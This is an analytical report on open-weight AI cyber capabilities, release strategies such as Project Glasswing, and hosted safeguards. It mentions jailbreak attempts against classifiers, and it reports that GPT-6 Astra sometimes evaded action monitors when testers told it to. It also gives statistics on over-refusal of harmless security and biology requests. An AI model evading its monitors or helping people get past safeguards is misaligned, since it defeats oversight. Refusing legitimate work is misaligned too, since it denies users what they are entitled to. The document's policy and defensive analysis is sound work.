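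The scoring method also matters, because Kimi K3 earned its 32% without once achieving the most serious result, running any code the attacker likes. The strongest models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3 did complete "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts, while the best hosted models completed it in six or seven. That network has no defenders or alarms, so success there suggests a threat to small, poorly protected organisations more than to a bank.

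GLM-5.3 came out in August and narrowed the gap again. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that CAISI called the model the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity so far and placed it about four months behind the leading American models. On 29 September Anthropic published its own tests comparing the model with Mythos Preview, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). According to Blanco, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview in 56.

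Those are success rates of 12.2% and 13.7%. If every attempt were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be

1.96 × √(0.122 × 0.878 / 410 + 0.137 × 0.863 / 410) ≈ 0.046

The difference of 1.5 points is well within the margin of 4.6 points. The true margin is probably wider, because 410 attempts at 41 flaws presumably means ten attempts at each, and a model that solves a flaw once is likely to solve it again. The test therefore shows that the models are close at this task, but can't show which is better.

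Anthropic's other results show a slightly larger gap between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview. On 100 tasks involving other software, GLM-5.3 gained full control of the program in 4% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never did. In a separate trial, GLM-5.3 found several previously unknown flaws in a popular browser and combined them into a working attack, with less than an hour of an expert's attention over one day. Anthropic says it reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer.

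Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings. It sells hosted models, Z.ai gives away a competing one, and a report that the free model is dangerous may send customers to Anthropic. However, announcing that a free model nearly equals Mythos Preview at building exploits can hardly help Anthropic. Other testers also found GLM-5.3 unusually capable. In tests by the security company Irregular, it completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for any openly available model.

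So there is little reason to doubt that GLM-5.3 is good at building exploits. Anthropic also concluded that the model, with its weak safeguards, significantly increases what malicious people can do. That claim is more debatable because it depends on what those people could do before.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the danger a release adds to what existing models and tools make possible. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues made the idea central to the debate over open-weight models with *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They ask anyone who claims that a release is dangerous to identify the threat, describe the risk and defences that exist without the model, and show what risk the model adds. The person making the claim should also consider how easily people could defend against the added risk, and state what remains uncertain. When they applied this framework to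 published research on misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, they found the research insufficient to establish the marginal risk.

Under their approach, a model is not dangerous just because it explains how a well-known poison works, if every library has the same explanation. But a model shouldn't be dismissed just because some of its answers are on the internet. It may still add danger by finding the right page, correcting a beginner's errors, or doing in minutes what used to take a week.

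It is hard to choose what to compare a released model with. In Anthropic's second test, the rate of full control rose from zero with GLM-5.2 to 4% with GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3 added nothing compared with Mythos Preview, but attackers had no general access to Mythos Preview. Other hosted models were open to the public, and whether they belong in the comparison depends on how often an attacker can get past the host's safeguards before the host closes the account. Honest evaluators could therefore choose different comparisons and reach different conclusions about the same release. The *International AI Safety Report* 2026 accepts marginal risk as a tool for analysis but warns that such comparisons can mislead, because they need a shared starting point and one is often hard to establish.

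Suppose that people using existing tools succeed at a harmful task in 20% of attempts, and people using a new model succeed in 26%. The release adds 6 percentage points to the success rate. If the developer's limit is an increase of 10 points, the developer can publish the model.

Even this simple result needs a large trial. With 200 attempts in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about 8 points, so the trial could easily miss a real rise of 6. Reducing the margin to 6 points takes about 380 attempts in each group. A trial that finds "no significant increase" may have been too small to detect one, but the finding still favors a developer that hopes to release the model.

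The success rate also doesn't measure how often people try. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a year, of which 200 succeed. At the new rate of 26%, 260 would succeed. But if the new model is so cheap that attackers make 2,000 attempts, 520 would succeed. The success rate rises by 6 points in both cases, but the number of successful attacks rises by 60 in the first and 320 in the second.

Models differ in cost. On tasks that both could solve every time, AISI found that Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. The gap was much larger for another pair, with Opus 4.5 at $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro at $0.28. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and someone running a model on their own computers would pay a different amount. Still, an open-weight model can add danger without any new capability if it makes a known attack cheap enough to try on everyone.

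### Five releases that each pass

Suppose four more developers follow the first. Each tests its model against the best one already available and finds a 6-point increase.

| Release | Success rate | Added to the previous release | Added to the original 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 26% | 6 points | 6 points |
| Second | 32% | 6 points | 12 points |
| Third | 38% | 6 points | 18 points |
| Fourth | 44% | 6 points | 24 points |
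| Fifth | 50% | 6 points | 30 points |

Every release stays within the 10-point limit, yet together they raise the success rate by 30 points. A critic of marginal risk can fairly object that the method approves a large increase as long as it happens in small steps. Each release raises the baseline, which makes the next developer's model look safer. A developer could also split one large improvement into two releases to stay within a limit that a single release would exceed.

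Supporters of the method can reply that each test correctly measured the danger its release would add. If the fifth developer keeps its model private, the success rate stays at 44% rather than returning to 20%, because nobody can recall the first four models. Refusing the fifth release prevents 6 points of added danger, not 30, and people lose whatever benefits the model would have brought. This reasoning is correct for a single developer acting alone, but it's a poor defence of a rule that all five developers followed. A regulator choosing a rule for all of them has to consider the whole 30 points.

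A regulator could compare every release with what was available on a fixed date. The second release would then fail, since it is 12 points above the original 20%. This stops the gradual increase but is harsh on the second developer. Its model adds no more than the first one did, and it may lose its chance to publish only because a competitor was quicker. The regulator could instead cap the success rate itself, whatever is already available. A cap of 40% would allow three releases and stop the fourth. Either rule works only if it covers most of the developers able to build such models, including those in other countries.

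Adding up the increases can also exaggerate the danger. If two developers publish almost identical models in the same week, each adds 6 points to what existed before, but together they add about 6, not 12. The sum ignores improvements in defences too. If better security cut the success rate by 3 points between releases, five releases would bring it to 38% instead of 50%. Testers should therefore retest the old tools whenever they test a new model, because the original 20% may be out of date.

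Evaluators can keep measuring marginal risk, which is how much a model adds to the risk from what is already available, and use the same test to measure how far the total risk has risen since a fixed date. A developer can use the first figure to judge what its own decision would change. A regulator could use the second to see when a series of reasonable decisions is raising the total risk to a level it doesn't want. Publishing both would take almost no extra work.

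### What attackers have done so far

For some models, there is now evidence of actual misuse as well as tests that estimate what people could do with them. The clearest case is child sexual abuse imagery. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and gets it removed, examined a forum on the dark web where users had posted more than 20,000 AI-generated images in one month. Its analysts assessed about 11,000 of them and judged nearly 3,000 to be illegal under British law. The charity reported that offenders could legally download everything they needed and make the images offline, where nobody could detect them.

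This is much stronger evidence of harm than a benchmark score. The image is itself the crime, so nobody has to guess whether an attack would have worked. But the figure covers only one forum in one month, and it doesn't measure how many of the offenders would have made or shared abuse images some other way. It also concerns image generators, which were causing serious harm when language models with similar licences were mostly a source of worry. A limit based only on weapons and hacking would not have covered the harm from image generators.

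The evidence on cyberattacks is harder to interpret. Joshua Saxe predicted a sharp change when GLM-5.2 came out. He argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that attackers could now run a nearly leading model without any host seeing what they do, and that criminals would soon sell access to such models as they already sell malware.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who argues for more open models, took a calmer view in his newsletter *Interconnects* on 6 October. According to Blanco's summary, Lambert pointed out that the weights of GLM-5.3 had been public for more than a month and nobody had publicly traced a grave attack to the model. He thought that even if Mythos Preview itself had leaked, the world would probably have been more or less fine, with more incidents but no sudden leap. He added that most known attacks involving AI had been publicly attributed to closed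 models. He also admitted that he still had a lot to learn about cybersecurity and that the answer would take years.

The absence of grave attacks in the first 40 days after the release is evidence against the most alarming predictions, but it is almost no evidence against rarer attacks. If the release caused one grave attack a year on average, and investigators traced every one immediately, the chance of seeing none in that time would still be about 90%. At one attack a month it would be about 26%, and at one a week about 0.3%, so weekly attacks are very unlikely. In practice, investigators miss some attacks and take time to trace others, which weakens the evidence further.

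The records also make open-weight models look less involved in attacks than they are. Hosts can publish reports on attacks they find in their logs, but downloaded copies usually leave no logs for a host to check, so hosted models would appear more often in public reports even if attackers used both kinds equally. Lambert's comparison is therefore weak evidence about which models attackers prefer, although it shows that a host's controls fail to stop some attackers.

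Lambert's point about the overall level of harm is stronger, because victims notice a crippled hospital or an empty bank account even if nobody knows which model the attacker used. If such harms stay about as common as before while models like GLM-5.3 spread, the worst predictions will become steadily less plausible. If the harms become more common, investigators will need to find out which models the attackers used, and sometimes they will learn this only months later, from a seized computer.

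## Choosing how widely to release a model

A developer has to decide who gets a model based on test results and a guess about how people will behave, because evidence about real attacks arrives months after a release, if at all. Besides publishing the weights or keeping them secret, it can start with a few trusted partners, open a hosted service to everyone, or delay releasing the weights for a few weeks. Each choice leaves the developer with different ways to correct a mistake.

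### From internal use to open weights

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, by Irene Solaiman, a Hugging Face researcher and lead author on OpenAI's GPT-2 report, places release options on a scale. The scale runs from fully closed through staged release, a hosted app, a programming interface and downloadable weights to fully open, where the training data and code are public too. The more open a system is, the more outsiders can learn about it and the less its developer can do about misuse. Solaiman treated vetting as a separate decision, since a developer can restrict either a hosted service or a download to people it approves. Vetting has since become important enough to count as its own step, which gives a developer six main choices.

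Internal use is the most closed option. The company's staff can use and test the model, and the company keeps full control of it. Outsiders can't check what the company says about the model and may not know it exists. Samples that the developer picks are a poor substitute for access. Solaiman mentions some that showed only animals or human silhouettes, so outsiders could learn little from them about how the system would portray people. Secrecy also depends on good security, because a thief who copies the weights has the whole model.

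Giving vetted partners access to a hosted model helps those partners, and the developer keeps all the controls that hosting provides and knows whom to contact when something looks wrong. But a partner's employee may share a password or show the screen to a friend, and competent defenders the developer hasn't heard of get no access.

Public hosted access usually reaches the most people, because they need only a phone or a laptop. Solaiman (2025), in *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, points out that a closed model with a simple interface can attract a mass audience, including people with bad intentions, while open weights may be useless to someone without the hardware to run them. The host keeps its controls, but jailbreaks can get past them. If the host stops the service, everyone loses access at once. Researchers see only what the interface shows them, although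 they can sometimes infer more. For example, the research group EleutherAI used OpenAI's interface to work out the sizes of GPT-3 models.

A developer can also open a hosted service first and publish the weights later, which gives it time to watch how people use the model and fix the problems they expose. It can't control new copies once the weights are public, so the delay helps only if the developer acts on what it learns before then. The plan fails if the weights leak early, as Stable Diffusion's did, or if the developer publishes on the promised date regardless of what testers find.

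Giving the weights to approved researchers allows work that a hosted service rarely permits, such as tracing how the network reaches an answer. The developer keeps a list of names and perhaps a signed agreement, but little technical control. Shortly before LLaMA leaked, Solaiman warned that restricting who can download a model is unreliable because researchers share files within their own circles. She still thought the restriction worthwhile as a barrier, which is fair if a leak would be a nuisance, but it's a poor plan if a leak would be a disaster.

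With open weights, anyone with suitable hardware can use, study and change the model, and the developer can only offer advice and better versions. A developer can switch to open weights from any other choice but can never switch back, which is a good reason to start cautiously. The developer still has to decide how long to stay cautious, because people who could have used the weights lose something every month they wait.

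### What people gain from weights they can keep

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5, then its newest public model, for all users. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the US government had ordered the company to keep foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so the model stayed off for everyone until 1 July. Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so few customers can have depended on it yet, but a business that had spent a year building on it would have been in serious trouble. Neither Anthropic nor the government could have switched off a copy running on that business's own computers.

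A host can also refuse work that a customer considers legitimate. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models after the safeguards on leading American models hindered the work. This is one incident, but it shows why a defender might want a model that no supplier can restrict.

This independence applies only to the copy a user already has. Hedlin (2026) observes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. Anyone who wants the next version therefore depends on a few Chinese companies continuing to release models.

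Hedlin also makes a commercial case for open weights, saying that they are often cheaper and that companies can train them for a particular task while keeping their data on their own systems. AISI's price comparison supports the claim about cost. But running a leading model privately is expensive. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights, which alone take up about 753 gigabytes of memory at one byte each. By early September, other people had published 37 quantized versions, which store each weight less precisely to save space. Even at half a byte each, the weights take up about 377 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary laptop holds. Most small users will rent such a model from a cloud company. They benefit from competition between suppliers and lower prices, but the cloud company can see their data. Full privacy is more realistic with smaller models.

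The evidence on neglected languages is mixed. BLOOM, an early multilingual model, came from an open project of more than 1,000 researchers, which shows that a community can build for languages that large companies might overlook. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a count by the code-sharing site GitHub of nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, up 98% in a year, with a surge of contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America, but notes that direct studies of the economic benefits are scarce. The count also doesn't show whether anyone got a better model in their own language. GLM-5.3's page listed only three fine-tuned versions in its first nine days, probably because few groups can afford to retrain such a large model.

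The benefit to independent research is easier to demonstrate. In September, Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, a competitor's model, and published unflattering results. Nobody needs the developer's permission to run such tests when the weights are public. Tse and colleagues add that some research into how models work requires the weights themselves. A customer of a hosted model has only the access the host allows.

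Many people want these benefits. Z.ai's page *GLM-5.3* showed 410,074 downloads by 6 September, nine days after the weights came out. That figure doesn't measure the number of users, because one company may download the same files many times and one copy on a server may serve thousands of people.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking to offer to the public, even as a hosted service. Its alternative, set out in *Project Glasswing* (2026) on 7 April, was to let eleven organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. More than 40 others that build or maintain such software also got access. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in free use, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens (fragments of text)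 and $125 per million output tokens. It had no plans to release this model generally. It hoped to offer equally capable models once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous answers, but did not say how often those safeguards would have to work.

On 2 June 2026 Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including power, water and healthcare companies (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic chose organisations whose software an attacker could use to cause a catastrophe, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect over 100 million people. Each also had to meet security requirements, which the announcement did not list.

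Anthropic reported that it and the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May, and that checking, reporting and repairing them was now slower than finding them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings reported by Anthropic as of November, of which only 217, or 0.6%, were marked as fixed. Nearly 12,000 of the findings had arrived since September, but only 15 of the fixes had. Another 1,654 findings were duplicates.

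VulnCheck is a security company with products to sell, and its count may miss repairs that partners made privately in their own software. Even so, neither point easily explains the low number of recorded fixes. Anthropic (2026) conceded in October that Glasswing had not yet reduced the risk of cyberattacks enough.

Restricting Mythos Preview gave defenders a head start, because attackers could otherwise have tried to misuse it from April. The head start ended 143 days after the Glasswing announcement, when Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which is about as good as Mythos Preview at building exploits. In June Anthropic had expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, but in less than three months anyone could download a model that was comparable on this one ability. Defenders seem to have spent much more of their head start finding flaws than repairing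 them.

### One model, released as Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two forms. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards and passed blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 went to Glasswing partners with some of those safeguards lifted. Both used the same underlying model, so the public could use it for ordinary programming, writing and analysis while vetted defenders used its hacking skills.

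This works only if the model stays hosted, because much of the difference between the two products is in the software around the model, which the host controls. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights, anyone able to remove the trained refusals would have had something close to Mythos 5.

The reasons for the timing were hard to follow from outside. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built safeguards robust enough to offer Mythos-level abilities to everyone, and that as far as it knew, no other developer had either. Fable 5 came out a week later. The statement and the release can be consistent, because Fable 5 blocked most security work, including much that was harmless, and so did not really offer the public those abilities. But a reader of the 2 June announcement could not have worked out what result would permit a release.

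The split also did not protect vetted partners from the government's order. They lost Mythos 5 on 12 June along with everyone else. Some American organisations regained access after the government approved it on 26 June, and Anthropic was still arranging access for the rest at the end of the month. A foreign hospital or power company could therefore lose access even if it was a trusted partner of an American host.

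In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with an existing scheme for security professionals, and the rules became much clearer. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the scheme exists because security skills are dual use and the public models block most security work. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the rules, which create three levels of vetted access.

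| Level | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised practice attacks and building exploits | Organisations only | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations only | Up to 25 | None |

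Applicants must prove who they are, describe their work and secure their accounts. The two higher levels also require background checks on staff. Anthropic normally keeps records of what participants do, and it can withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees them breaking its policies. Applicants can at least read these conditions beforehand, which most organisations hoping to join Glasswing in the spring could not do.

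### GLM-5.3's two weeks

Z.ai faced a similar problem with GLM-5.3, a model whose weights it planned to publish. When it announced the model on 14 August, it warned that GLM-5.3 was very good at finding and exploiting flaws, and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks. Selected security partners tried the model first, in controlled settings. Z.ai then widened hosted access, and published the weights on 28 August. It acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used them after that.

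According to Tse and colleagues, Z.ai published the model only once its safety evaluations and preparations were complete. Three of the eight contributors to their framework worked at Z.ai, so this is partly the company's account of itself. Tse and colleagues do not say what result would have stopped the release. Z.ai's page for the model lists scores on 16 capability benchmarks, but no safety test results or criteria for publishing. The company had announced the length of the delay before testing was over. It might have extended the delay after a bad result, but outsiders could not tell which results it would have considered bad.

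The delay gave the chosen partners two weeks with the model before attackers could download it. Z.ai said its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, and offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. Two weeks is enough to warn the maintainers of a few important programs, but Glasswing's record suggests it is far too little time to repair thousands of flaws. It is also short for studying a model's effects on society, which *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* says generally takes at least several weeks and sometimes years. OpenAI took nine months to release GPT-2 in full.

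Z.ai also meant to use the two-week delay to strengthen the model's safeguards, but Anthropic still called them weak a month later. A developer could address such doubts by publishing results from the same safety test run before and after a delay. Without that comparison, the clearest benefit of Z.ai's delay is that it gave defenders warning.

### Tying openness to demonstrated safety

Several groups want developers to stop deciding case by case how widely to release a model. Özcan and colleagues, of the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, propose that developers open a model only as far as they can show is safe. Most models could remain open. A model above a danger threshold but valuable to science would go only to verified researchers, much as the medical database UK Biobank restricts who can use its data. Other researchers could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a closed environment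 that doesn't give them the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier.

Özcan and colleagues were responding to an inconsistency. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its hosted model Claude Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction. DeepSeek's updated R1, which anyone could download, outscored it on a set of general benchmarks. As Özcan and colleagues acknowledge, general benchmarks don't measure weapons risk, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but nobody could tell without a shared test.

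The proposal puts the burden of proof on the developer, while Kapoor and colleagues put it on whoever claims that a release adds danger. When the evidence is weak, the proposal would keep an untested model closed, and Kapoor and colleagues' rule would allow its release. If David Krueger is right that current tests can reveal danger but can't establish safety, a strict reading of "demonstrated safety" would block the release of every powerful model. Özcan and colleagues ask for credible evidence that the developer can manage the risks, which is more achievable, but they leave safety institutes to set the thresholds.

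Toh and Jain offer a more mechanical rule. Their first tier is for learning, and its models can have open weights and anonymous users. The second, for research and business, requires more identification as models become more capable. The third is for the most capable systems, whose weights stay private and whose users are vetted organisations. An independent evaluator rates a system from 1 to 3 on its capability (*C*), its autonomy (*A*), the possible consequences in its field (*D*), and its declared use and safety record (*S*). The highest rating decides the tier:

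*T* = max(*T*<sub>C</sub>, *T*<sub>A</sub>, *T*<sub>D</sub>, *T*<sub>S</sub>)

Suppose a company offers a homework assistant that rates 1 for its field and its declared use, and 2 for capability. If it can also work for hours with authority to send messages and spend money, it rates 3 for autonomy, which puts the whole system in the top tier. Under this rule, a developer can't get a lower tier by declaring a harmless use when the system has a dangerous ability.

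Autonomy is hard to rate in a downloadable model because it depends heavily on the software around the weights, which anyone can add later. Evaluators who rate the model as shipped will underestimate what users can turn it into, but assuming the most autonomous version might put nearly every useful model in the top tier. Although Toh and Jain recognise that users can build agents from published weights, they do not specify in their rule which version to rate.

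The framework by Tse and colleagues (November 2026) sorts releases into three zones. In the green zone, the risk is acceptable even after someone removes the safeguards or retrains the model to do harm, so the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with extra protection, so the developer releases the model in stages, limits it to approved users, or provides hosted access. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. The boundaries depend on where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do after hostile retraining, and how well society can cope. An open-weight model therefore reaches a danger threshold at a lower level of ability than a hosted one.

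This is the only one of the three proposals designed specifically for developers of open weights, and its test for the green zone is good. But it should be clearer about when a model can leave the yellow zone. That zone's extra protections don't carry over to downloaded copies, so a staged release should end in publication only when the model meets the green test. If GLM-5.3 needed restrictions on 14 August, Z.ai should be able to say what, other than the passing of two weeks, had made them unnecessary by 28 August. The reason could be better safeguards in the weights, repairs to vulnerable software, or evidence that the first estimate of the danger was too high.

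### A table for the decision

A developer could combine these proposals with the tests of added danger by choosing the last row whose description fits its model and writing down the conditions before it sees the final results.

| What the developer knows | Widest release to consider | What it needs first | When to stop or step back |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has not tested the model with the safeguards removed | Internal use | Secure storage for the weights and a plan for testing | Staff can't contain the model or protect the weights |
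| The model could add serious danger, and no safeguard blocks this reliably | Vetted partners | Published entry rules, usage records, help with repairs | A partner misuses or shares its access |
| Hosted safeguards block the dangerous uses reliably | Public hosted access, with a fuller version for vetted users | A team to fix jailbreaks and notice of interruptions for customers | A jailbreak unlocks the dangerous uses |
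| Researchers need the weights, and a leak would be tolerable | Weights for approved researchers | Identity checks and secure computers | New tests show that a leak would do serious harm |
| The danger should fall to an acceptable level after specific repairs | Hosted access now, weights later | A list of the repairs and a test for publishing | The repairs are late or the model fails the test |
| The danger is acceptable even after hostile retraining | Open weights | An outside check and full documentation | New evidence arrives before publication |

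Deciding what is "acceptable" still requires judgment. The developer should weigh the danger its own release adds, and the total rise in danger since a fixed date, against what people would lose by waiting. Two honest developers could weigh these differently and choose different rows. Writing the conditions down lets outsiders see where the developers disagree and makes it harder for either to change the test when a competitor publishes first.

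### Vetting and the well connected

Half of these choices require someone to decide who deserves access, and Glasswing's first partners were mostly among the world's largest technology companies. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. At the same time, OpenAI was vetting defenders for a less restricted version of GPT-5.5. Some of the chosen companies, such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, so early access may help them compete with smaller rivals as well as defend against attackers. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, described the news as bad for "those of us who are not trusted partners".

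Anthropic had a reasonable defence for starting with big organisations. A flaw in a major operating system endangers far more people than a flaw in a small company's website, and a short list is easier to supervise. This defence weakens as similar models spread, because attackers can then target the small company too. In June, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. It had given access to about 200, which is at most one in a thousand if "hundreds of thousands" means at least 200,000.

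The October rules are fairer. An independent researcher can get Defense Access with a photo ID and a paid account, and a small testing firm without the usual accreditation can qualify for Red Team Access with two certified testers, a year-old business registration and evidence of recent work. Anthropic has also set aside $35 million in free use for groups that help open-source maintainers, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. This support matters because a volunteer who receives hundreds of machine-written reports needs help fixing flaws more than another tool for finding them.

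Large organisations still have some advantages. Individuals can't apply for the two higher levels, however skilled they are. Existing Glasswing members moved straight to Specialized Access, while newcomers have to show that they are authorised to test critical systems and go through a review that involves the US government. Foreign applicants may reasonably wonder how that review will treat them.

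Releasing a model's weights openly avoids the unfairness of vetting, but it also gives attackers access. A developer that prefers vetting could reduce the unfairness by publishing how many applicants it accepts, broken down by applicants' size and country, and by letting someone outside the company hear appeals. Under Anthropic's rules, a rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, but the new application also goes to Anthropic.

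## Controls on a model its developer hosts

Most people use a model's public version without applying for vetted access, so the host has to judge their requests while knowing very little about them. Suppose someone pastes the code of a small online shop into Claude Fable 5 and asks it to find security flaws in the code. The request could come from the shop's owner or from a thief who has copied the code. The host has several chances to tell the owner from the thief, some before the model answers and some weeks later, but none is reliable on its own.

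### Who is asking

The host first checks the account. It usually knows the user's e-mail address, payment method and past activity, which is enough to block a banned user who signs up again with the same details. OpenAI also uses this information to decide how strict to be. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refuses a wider range of security requests when the account looks risky. Anthropic loosens its rules for customers it has verified.

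An account with no signs of misuse is weak evidence that its user is honest. Some developers copy a rival's model by training their own on its answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes them using thousands of fake accounts to do this. Criminals also use passwords stolen from business customers. A customer who has passed every check can sell the use of the account to strangers, and the host may struggle to tell the reseller from an ordinary app with many users.

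Stricter identity checks would stop some of this, but they would also exclude people who lack the right documents or have good reason to stay anonymous. Some people are excluded even with the right documents. When Anthropic introduced Mythos 5.1, the less restricted version of Fable 5's successor, it offered the model only to a set of American organisations, so a virologist in Kenya could not use its biology capabilities, however good her credentials.

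### Four categories of security request

Classifiers then check the request itself. Fable 5's classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. Anthropic trains the cybersecurity classifiers to sort requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Anthropic's rule for Fable 5 in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware, sabotaging power or water systems, hiding from security software | Block everything |
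| High-risk dual use | Practice attacks on a client's network, building exploits, finding flaws that other models miss | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign | Writing secure code, fixing known flaws, reading logs, responding to an attack | Allow, apart from mistakes |

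Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, but it judges that the prohibited category as a whole helps attackers much more. In the high-risk category, the same work can be a crime or a routine job for a security firm, depending on whether the system's owner has agreed to it, and the text of a request rarely proves that the owner has.

The request about the online shop falls between the two middle categories. The work is low-risk if the code has ordinary flaws that many models could find, and high-risk if it has a flaw that only a leading expert would notice. But the classifier has to assign a category before anyone knows which kind of flaw the code has. The right category also changes over time, because in six months a free model may be able to find a flaw that only Fable 5 can find today.

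Anthropic handles such doubts with what it calls a safety margin. It sets the classifiers to block requests that don't look very clearly safe, even though some of them are probably harmless. A wider margin catches more harmful requests but also frustrates more users with honest ones. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for its earlier models, and a new classifier added before the model's return in July flagged harmless coding requests even more often.

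A blocked user gets a notice and an answer from a weaker model, initially Opus 4.8. Someone blocked by mistake therefore loses much less, since Opus 4.8 can find plenty of flaws in an online shop. Anthropic reported at launch that fewer than 5% of sessions fell back to the weaker model. That average includes people who used the model for essays and spreadsheets, so it doesn't show how often the switch interrupted people who work in security.

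Early tests of the classifiers were encouraging. Fable 5 complied with none of one outside tester's single harmful requests about planning attacks, building exploits and avoiding detection, even when the tester added any of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. However, single requests and known jailbreaks are the easiest attacks to stop. Outside researchers also spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour, and found none, but AISI made progress towards one in a brief test before launch.

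### Refusals and checks on the answer

If the classifiers let a request through, the model may still refuse it because of its training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison probably overstates Astra's improvement, because OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreak prompts was designed to defeat earlier models. The improvement is still large, but Astra failed to refuse about one request in 12.

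A model that refuses dangerous requests more reliably can also refuse more harmless ones. On OpenAI's tests of the most dangerous biology requests, the share of unsafe responses fell from 5.7% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.2% with Astra. On harmless biology requests, wrong refusals rose from 1.1% to 2.2%. OpenAI calls this a slight regression, which is fair given the gain in safety, but a biology teacher would have twice as many harmless requests refused.

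Combining refusals with classifiers helps most if they fail on different requests. Suppose a classifier misses 1% of harmful requests and the model fails to refuse 8.5%. If the failures were unrelated, about one harmful request in 1,200 would get past both. In practice they are related, because a harmful request that appears innocent is more likely to get past both. OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers to weaken this link.

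The host can also check the answer while the model is writing it. If Fable 5 began to write an exploit for the online shop instead of listing its flaws, a classifier could stop it, even though the request had seemed acceptable. OpenAI's classifiers for GPT-5.6 also monitor the model's internal activity as it writes, according to NeuralTrust, which sells AI security products. If that activity suggests that harmful text is coming, the system pauses the answer and runs a separate check to determine whether to continue.

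A check on a single answer can't catch harm that comes from combining several harmless answers. It can also come too late when a model takes actions, such as running programs or sending messages. OpenAI therefore monitors Astra's reasoning and actions whenever the model uses tools, and stops work that seems to exceed what the user authorised. Someone using ChatGPT may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through the programming interface stops. In OpenAI's tests, Astra could sometimes evade such monitors when testers told it to try.

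### Thirty days of logs

The host has to keep records and compare them to catch a harmful project that someone has split across several days and accounts. Since Fable 5's launch, Anthropic has kept all requests to its most capable models, and the models' answers, for at least 30 days. Anthropic's *Covered Models* states that the company then deletes them unless a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them longer. Automated systems review the records first. Anthropic says it logs any access by its staff and does not train models on data retained under this rule.

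Anthropic already kept the conversations of people on its consumer plans, so the new rule mainly affected businesses that had paid for a service under which Anthropic stored nothing. Many had promised their own clients the same. A law firm can't easily let an outside company hold privileged documents for a month, even for a good reason.

*Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes an alternative that Anthropic designed after talks with more than 100 customers, including the largest American banks. Anthropic offers to let a business keep the records in its own cloud storage, where Anthropic's software scans them for signs of misuse. The software sends its warnings to the customer, whose staff review them. This should work well when a criminal has stolen an employee's password, but it is less reassuring when the customer itself is misusing the model.

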